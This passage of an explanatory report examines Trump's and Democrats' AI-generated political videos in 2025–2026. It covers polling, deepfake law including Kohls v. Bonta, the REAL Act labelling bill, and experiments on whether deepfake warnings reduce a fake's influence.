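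Republicans lost the midterm elections on 3 November, and by 8 November Trump was posting AI videos again (Buchanan (2026), in *Trump Sparks 25th Amendment Call With Deranged Cartoon Video*). Some of that month's posts were not visibly absurd like the robots. On 15 November he shared a video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway, which the fact-checking site Lead Stories had identified as AI-made in April (Willis (2026), in *Trump drops 'absolutely sickening' AI troop video*). About a week later he posted a clip whose narrator sounded like Rachel Maddow, the liberal television host (Neal (2026), in *Trump, 80, Self-Soothes With Unhinged 6:30AM Video*). Maddow said the clip was fabricated and that she had not narrated it.

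Of the later AI media, the Maddow clip most resembles the fake Schumer speech because it also imitates a critic's voice. Henry Ajder, a deepfake specialist quoted in The Irish Times, said that realistic AI content can change how people see someone even after they learn that it is fake. If he is right, a denial like Maddow's or Schumer's undoes only part of the damage, and replying that nobody was fooled does not show that the clips were harmless.

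On 3 December Trump reposted "It's a Wonderful America", a parody of the 1946 film *It's a Wonderful Life* in which Ronald Reagan shows Trump a country where he never ran for president. James (2026), in *Trump Questions Becoming President in AI Video*, traced it to The United Spot, an account that describes its output as satire. According to Boniello (2026), in *Trump Posts Fever Dream AI Video of Himself*, Obama tells Biden in the video to relax and "let the autopen do the work", a version of the Republican charge that others ran Biden's presidency for him. Here too, opponents speak invented lines that confirm an accusation, though the presence of Reagan, who is dead, makes the fiction obvious. Three days later Trump shared a video, apparently also AI-made, of babies saluting soldiers, with the comment "So cute!!!" (Raw Story, *'So cute!' Trump gushes over seemingly fake video of talking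 babies*, 2026).

### Democratic use

Democrats use AI images too. California Governor Gavin Newsom has repeatedly posted them to ridicule Trump, and in August 2025 his press office began imitating the president's capital letters and heroic self-portraits. Representative Josh Gottheimer ran a television ad in his 2025 campaign for governor of New Jersey in which an AI version of himself boxed Trump. AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026) noted that some of the president's rivals had adopted a similar style.

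Newsom's press office is a government office, so anyone who objects in principle to official AI mockery has to object to his posts as well. His posts differ from the first video because parodying Trump's manner doesn't require faking a confession from him. Fake voices have also come from the Democratic side. In 2024, a consultant who had worked for Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips admitted using AI to imitate Biden's voice in automated calls that discouraged people from voting.

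### What the polls measured

A YouGov (2025) survey provides the most direct evidence of public opinion. From 20 to 22 October 2025, YouGov showed three of Trump's AI videos to 1,091 US adult citizens from its opt-in panel. It weighted the sample to match the population, and the margin of error was about four percentage points. The survey did not include either sombrero video.

| Video shown | Had already seen it | All: disapprove / approve of Trump posting it | Republicans: disapprove / approve |
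|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jet and protesters | 36% | 70% / 19% | 43% / 42% |
| Arrest of Obama | 15% | 69% / 21% | 38% / 48% |
| "Trump Gaza" | 18% | 66% / 20% | 35% / 45% |

More than nine in ten Democrats and over 70% of independents disapproved of each video. Republicans were divided, and the word they chose most often for the fighter-jet clip was "funny". Most respondents were seeing the videos for the first time, and people may react differently to a clip played by a pollster than to one shared by a friend. The Obama video, like the sombrero posts, degraded a Democrat, but it involved no ethnic costume or dispute over a funding bill, so its figures are at best a rough guide to public opinion of the sombrero posts. In the same survey, 53% said Trump's social media posts were always or usually inappropriate, and 74% wanted more regulation of AI.

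Between 13 and 16 February 2026, a week after the Obama clip came down, The Economist and YouGov asked 1,682 citizens whether they would use the word "racist" to describe Trump. The Independent reports that 47% said yes, 24% said no and 29% had no opinion. The share who said yes was 90% among Democrats, 48% among independents and 5% among Republicans. A single poll cannot show whether the clip or the earlier sombrero videos changed anyone's mind.

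By September, Boak reported that the memes had not raised Trump's general approval. An AP-NORC poll in July put it at 33%, and the share who strongly approved had fallen to 15% from 22% shortly after he took office. Petrol then cost 30% more than a year earlier, and most adults said the Iran war had not been worth it, so the approval figures are not evidence that the posts harmed him. Kevin Madden, a Republican strategist, thought the memes could energise Trump's base but said the voters likely to decide the midterms "are not going to be won over with memes".

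## The rules for official AI media and the labelling bill of December 2025

Critics of the sombrero videos complained that they were fake, that they were insulting and that they came from the White House. These complaints raise separate questions about whether the media deceives, whether it demeans someone, and whether it uses the authority or property of the state. A rule that addresses one of these questions may not address the others.

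### Deception, ridicule and official use

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas et al., 2025) classifies AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, influencers and political consultants. It calls an obvious attack a "deep roast" and uses "deepfake" only for a hidden one, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The second video, with its band of Trumps, is a deep roast. The first is a mixture, because the hat was obviously fake but the imitation of Schumer's voice could mislead someone who was only half watching.

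An obvious fake can still persuade. An Indian political consultant told Daepp and colleagues that his team had made an image of a candidate cartoonish so that viewers would know it was AI. He said that people who understood the narrative "do not care whether the image is real". This is his opinion, not a measured effect, but it weakens Vance's defence that no one would believe the sombrero was real.

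Both videos demean Jeffries, whether or not they are racist. The use of AI matters little, because a hand-drawn cartoon of him in the same hat would raise the same complaint, even if it were labelled as a cartoon.

Whether the videos used the authority of the state depends on where they appeared. Trump's own accounts are personal, but the briefing-room screens are government property. The White House account on X is also official, and Tuquero notes that it carries the grey check mark X reserves for government accounts.

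### Why existing law did not reach them

No federal law required a label on either video. In June 2026 there was still no federal standard for identifying AI-made media, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* (2026). President Joe Biden had called for labelling standards in a 2023 executive order, which Trump rescinded. Congress had legislated on AI images only to combat sexual abuse, in a law Trump signed in May 2025. Regulators also apply older rules to AI voices in robocalls and to fraudsters who impersonate businesses or government bodies, but neither use covers a president mocking a senator. The Hatch Act, the main federal limit on partisan activity by government employees, exempts the president and vice president but not their staff.

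The states have done more, with 26 restricting AI imitations of political candidates by Bloomberg Law's count. These laws mostly protect candidates during a set period before an election. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a 2019 Texas law covers the last 30 days and that a 2024 California law, AB 2839, covered the last 120. Trump posted the videos 13 months before Jeffries's seat was next up for election and three years before Schumer's was.

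California's law had also failed in court a month before the first video. On 29 August 2025, Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The law had allowed anyone who received "materially deceptive" election media to sue for damages. It covered images and sound that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record, and it permitted parody only with a label.

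The lead plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, makes satirical videos under the name "Mr Reagan". In July 2024 he posted one in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", according to his lawyers (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Like the fake Schumer speech, the video is a mock confession in an artificial voice.

Mendez accepted that political deepfakes can influence voters and that California had a compelling interest in regulating them. But the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one, and it set easier terms for some speakers than for others. Courts apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, to such distinctions, which requires a state to use the least restrictive means available. Mendez found that California had less restrictive options. It could have limited the law to false statements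 about when and where to vote, allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue, or relied on fact-checking and tools such as Community Notes, the corrections that users add to posts on X.

The exception for labelled parody did not save the law. In many videos the required notice would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also found the law too vague, because nobody can reliably predict whether a clip will harm a candidate. His example was a satirical AI video, very similar to one Trump posted a month later, in which a candidate calls for open borders and amnesty for undocumented immigrants. Such a video might please the candidate's supporters and put off other voters.

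Earlier that August, Mendez had struck down a companion law, AB 2655, which would have required platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025)). California appealed on 19 September 2025, and the lawyers' case page lists briefs from both sides in early 2026 but no appeal ruling. In March, two free-speech groups supported the challengers in FIRE and TechFreedom's *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). A district court's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, so other states' laws remain in force unless someone successfully challenges them too.

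Mendez pointed out that people whose reputations suffer from a fake can still sue for defamation. Schumer would have had difficulty winning such a case, because a public official has to show that the speaker knowingly or recklessly presented a falsehood as fact, and Trump could have replied that the clip was an obvious joke. Ridicule is even harder to challenge. In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) considers whether the exceptions for obscenity, hate speech or fighting words could cover harmful AI content and concludes that none comfortably fits. Mei considers this a serious weakness in First Amendment doctrine but does not dispute that it is the current law.

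### What the platforms did

X's policy on synthetic media has long barred posts likely to deceive people and cause harm, except for memes and satire that do not cause significant confusion. The second video easily fits that exception. The first is more arguable because of the voice, but X could have cited the hat and the music as reasons not to act. It is unclear whether Truth Social had any labelling rule. Press accounts mention no label from either platform on either video.

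Neither company was a likely enforcer, because Truth Social belongs to Trump's media company and X is fighting California's deepfake legislation in court (*Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp*).

### The REAL Act

On 10 December 2025, ten weeks after the videos, Representatives Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on the government's own AI media. The bill was H.R. 6571, the *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), or REAL Act. In his office's *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025), Foster said that people should be able to trust official information and that the rules should cover "our nation's highest office".

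The central clause forbids a federal official to "publish, disseminate, or otherwise release" content that generative AI has created or manipulated unless it carries a disclaimer. The bill defines a federal official as the president, the vice president, or any officer or employee of an agency, including the Executive Office of the President. The official who releases the content is responsible for labelling it, so Trump could not avoid the requirement by saying somebody else made an image.

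The disclaimer must be prominent and in plain language, and it must include three things:

- a statement that generative AI created or manipulated the content;
- a brief explanation of how it did so;
- a brief explanation of the technology or method.

A tag reading "made with AI" would not be enough. An official who reposts a clip from an unknown source, as Trump often does, might be unable to supply the second and third items and would then have to find that information or not post the clip.

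The bill's five exceptions include communications not meant for the public, and classified material if the agency keeps a compliant description to accompany any unclassified release. The bill also exempts minor edits that do not change the meaning, such as cropping or a text overlay, and routine text drafted with AI if agency staff review it before publication. FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill asks agencies to label AI-generated content* describes the review exception as covering any reviewed content, but the clause applies only to text, so staff review would not exempt a video.

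The last exception covers personal posts. The content must be unrelated to the official's duties, and the official must release it on a personal, non-government account or other medium. A post that meets only one of these conditions still needs a label, so the bill covers some posts on personal accounts, although the sponsors' press release describes it as applying to "official government channels".

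### How the bill would have treated the videos

Trump's Truth Social account would probably pass the test of being personal and non-government, but the sombrero posts would almost certainly fail the other test. Trump had met Jeffries and Schumer that day to negotiate government funding, which is part of a president's job, and the videos mocked them over that negotiation. He could argue that the videos were party politics and not official business, but that would be hard to reconcile with the White House's statement that the sombreros would continue until Democrats reopened the government. Both posts would have needed a label, as would Trump's copy of the first video on X.

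The exception would more easily cover other AI posts on Trump's feed. A film parody about how America would have fared without him has little to do with any official duty, and he could probably share it unlabelled from a personal account. The bill does not define what counts as "related to" an official's duties, so many less clear-cut posts would be disputed.

The personal exception could not apply to the White House posts on X because they came from a government account. Reposting Trump's video would count as disseminating it.

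The briefing-room loop would also have needed a label, because the bill covers more than social media and the screens belong to the government. Officials might have argued that a display inside the White House was not meant for public release, but they were showing it to the press. The label would have had to be visible, since the videos played without sound for much of the afternoon.

### Enforcement and status

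The White House could have complied with the bill and still shown both videos all afternoon. A labelled video remains lawful however insulting it is, and the bill does not restrict the use of government screens for ridicule. The bill addresses deception, and whether officials must label a video depends on their role.

If the president, an agency head or the Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit office, found a violation, the president or agency would have to retract the content as far as possible, publicly admit the breach, explain how it happened and, where appropriate, issue a corrected version. After a finding by the Comptroller General or an inspector general, they would have 30 days to send a corrective plan to Congress and to the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office. If no plan arrived, or if the official broke the rule again, the Comptroller General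 would issue corrective actions. Employees could face discipline, and contractors could lose their contracts. The bill includes no fines and does not give people like Schumer a right to sue.

These measures would put some pressure on a press aide but much less on a president. No superior can discipline the president, who would send the corrective plan to a subordinate, the director of OMB. The director would also write the detailed rules on the wording and placement of labels. Tuquero reports that on the second day of the shutdown Trump posted an AI video of the director, Russ Vought, as the Grim Reaper. The duty to label would begin 90 days after enactment, but OMB would have 180 days to issue its rules, so the duty could take effect before the rules exist. The bill's most useful provision may be the annual audit, which the president and vice president would have to publish on a White House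 website, because Congress and reporters could pursue a false or missing audit.

The bill has no recorded progress beyond its referral to the House Oversight committee, the latest action listed on the advocacy site Modern Action's page *Contact Congress about H.R. 6571*. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still included the bill in June. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it. A later House bill, the *AI Ads Act* (2026), would apply existing bans on misrepresenting campaign authority and on fraudulent fundraising to AI content. It would not have covered the sombrero videos because they did neither.

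### Do viewers discount a video once they know it is fake?

The case for the REAL Act depends partly on whether labels work. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with fake confessions, so their work is unusually relevant to the Schumer speech. In the second of their three experiments, 275 Americans watched a one-minute video of a fictional local official, "John Carter". Some saw a deepfake of him admitting to taking a bribe, either with no warning, after a general warning that deepfakes exist, or after a specific warning that this video was one. A control group saw the real video with background noise covering the confession. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

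| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Control video, confession obscured | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The specific warning greatly reduced the deepfake's influence but did not remove it. Disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the remaining influence. Of the 47 people who had received either warning and said they thought the deepfake was fake, 21 still relied on it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

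The groups were small, with only 34 people receiving the specific warning, but the other two experiments had similar results. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the framing of the task may explain some of the effect. Participants judged an invented man and knew little about him beyond the video, whereas most viewers of the first video already had an opinion of Schumer. The experiment also used a serious confession, while the first video was a parody with mariachi music. We therefore cannot infer from the experiment's percentages how many people the fake Schumer persuaded.

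Larger studies also suggest that labels have limited effects. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments, each with 1,250 people, using a deepfake witness who accused a fictional politician of a hit-and-run. Warnings again only partly reduced the deepfake's influence. A Stanford experiment with 1,500 Americans, described by FedScoop, tested labels on written policy messages. The labels changed people's beliefs about whether AI had written a message, but the researchers found no significant change in how persuasive it was.

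A label on the first video would probably have helped some viewers without undoing the accusation. It would also have made the clip harder to pass off as real, at least until someone cropped the label out.

### The disagreement over the norm

Katherine Ognyanova, a communication scholar at Rutgers University, told Tuquero that presidents have distorted reality before but that "there is no precedent for this regular dissemination of deepfakes from the Oval Office". She also said the joke defence helps the president, because the videos attract attention and he can call them parody if anyone objects.

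Tevi Troy, a presidential historian at the Ronald Reagan Institute, sees more continuity, describing AI as the latest medium a president has adapted to, as Franklin Roosevelt did with radio and John F. Kennedy with television. The comparison works well for the images of Trump as a superhero, which are self-promotion in a new medium. It works less well for the first video, which put invented words in the mouth of an opponent, Schumer, because Roosevelt used radio to broadcast his own words.

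Michael Spikes of Northwestern University is more concerned about trust. He argues that the public should be able to expect accurate, verified information from the government, and that sharing such images erodes this expectation. Trust in genuine footage can also suffer. In September 2025, a few weeks before the sombrero videos, a reporter asked Trump about a clip of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window. Trump called it AI, although an official had already told *Time* that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He then said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI". This tactic can work, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that a specific warning made people more likely to think that a real video was fake.

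Opponents of compulsory labels worry more about the government's power over speech. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar quoted by Belanger, welcomed the 2024 order that first blocked California's law and said that "government regulation is not an appropriate solution" to problems deepfakes might cause. His argument is strong for Kohls, a private satirist whom strangers could have sued, but much weaker for a White House employee who runs a government account. The First Amendment protects people from the government and does not give agencies a right to publish unlabelled fakes.

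Trump's personal account is the difficult case, because a president is also a party politician with a right to mock opponents. The REAL Act's exemption for personal posts unrelated to official duties is meant to protect that right. But a president's jokes about opponents are often about government business, so the bill would require labels on much of his political humour. A president might also argue that Congress cannot dictate how he addresses the public, an issue that *Kohls v. Bonta* did not raise.
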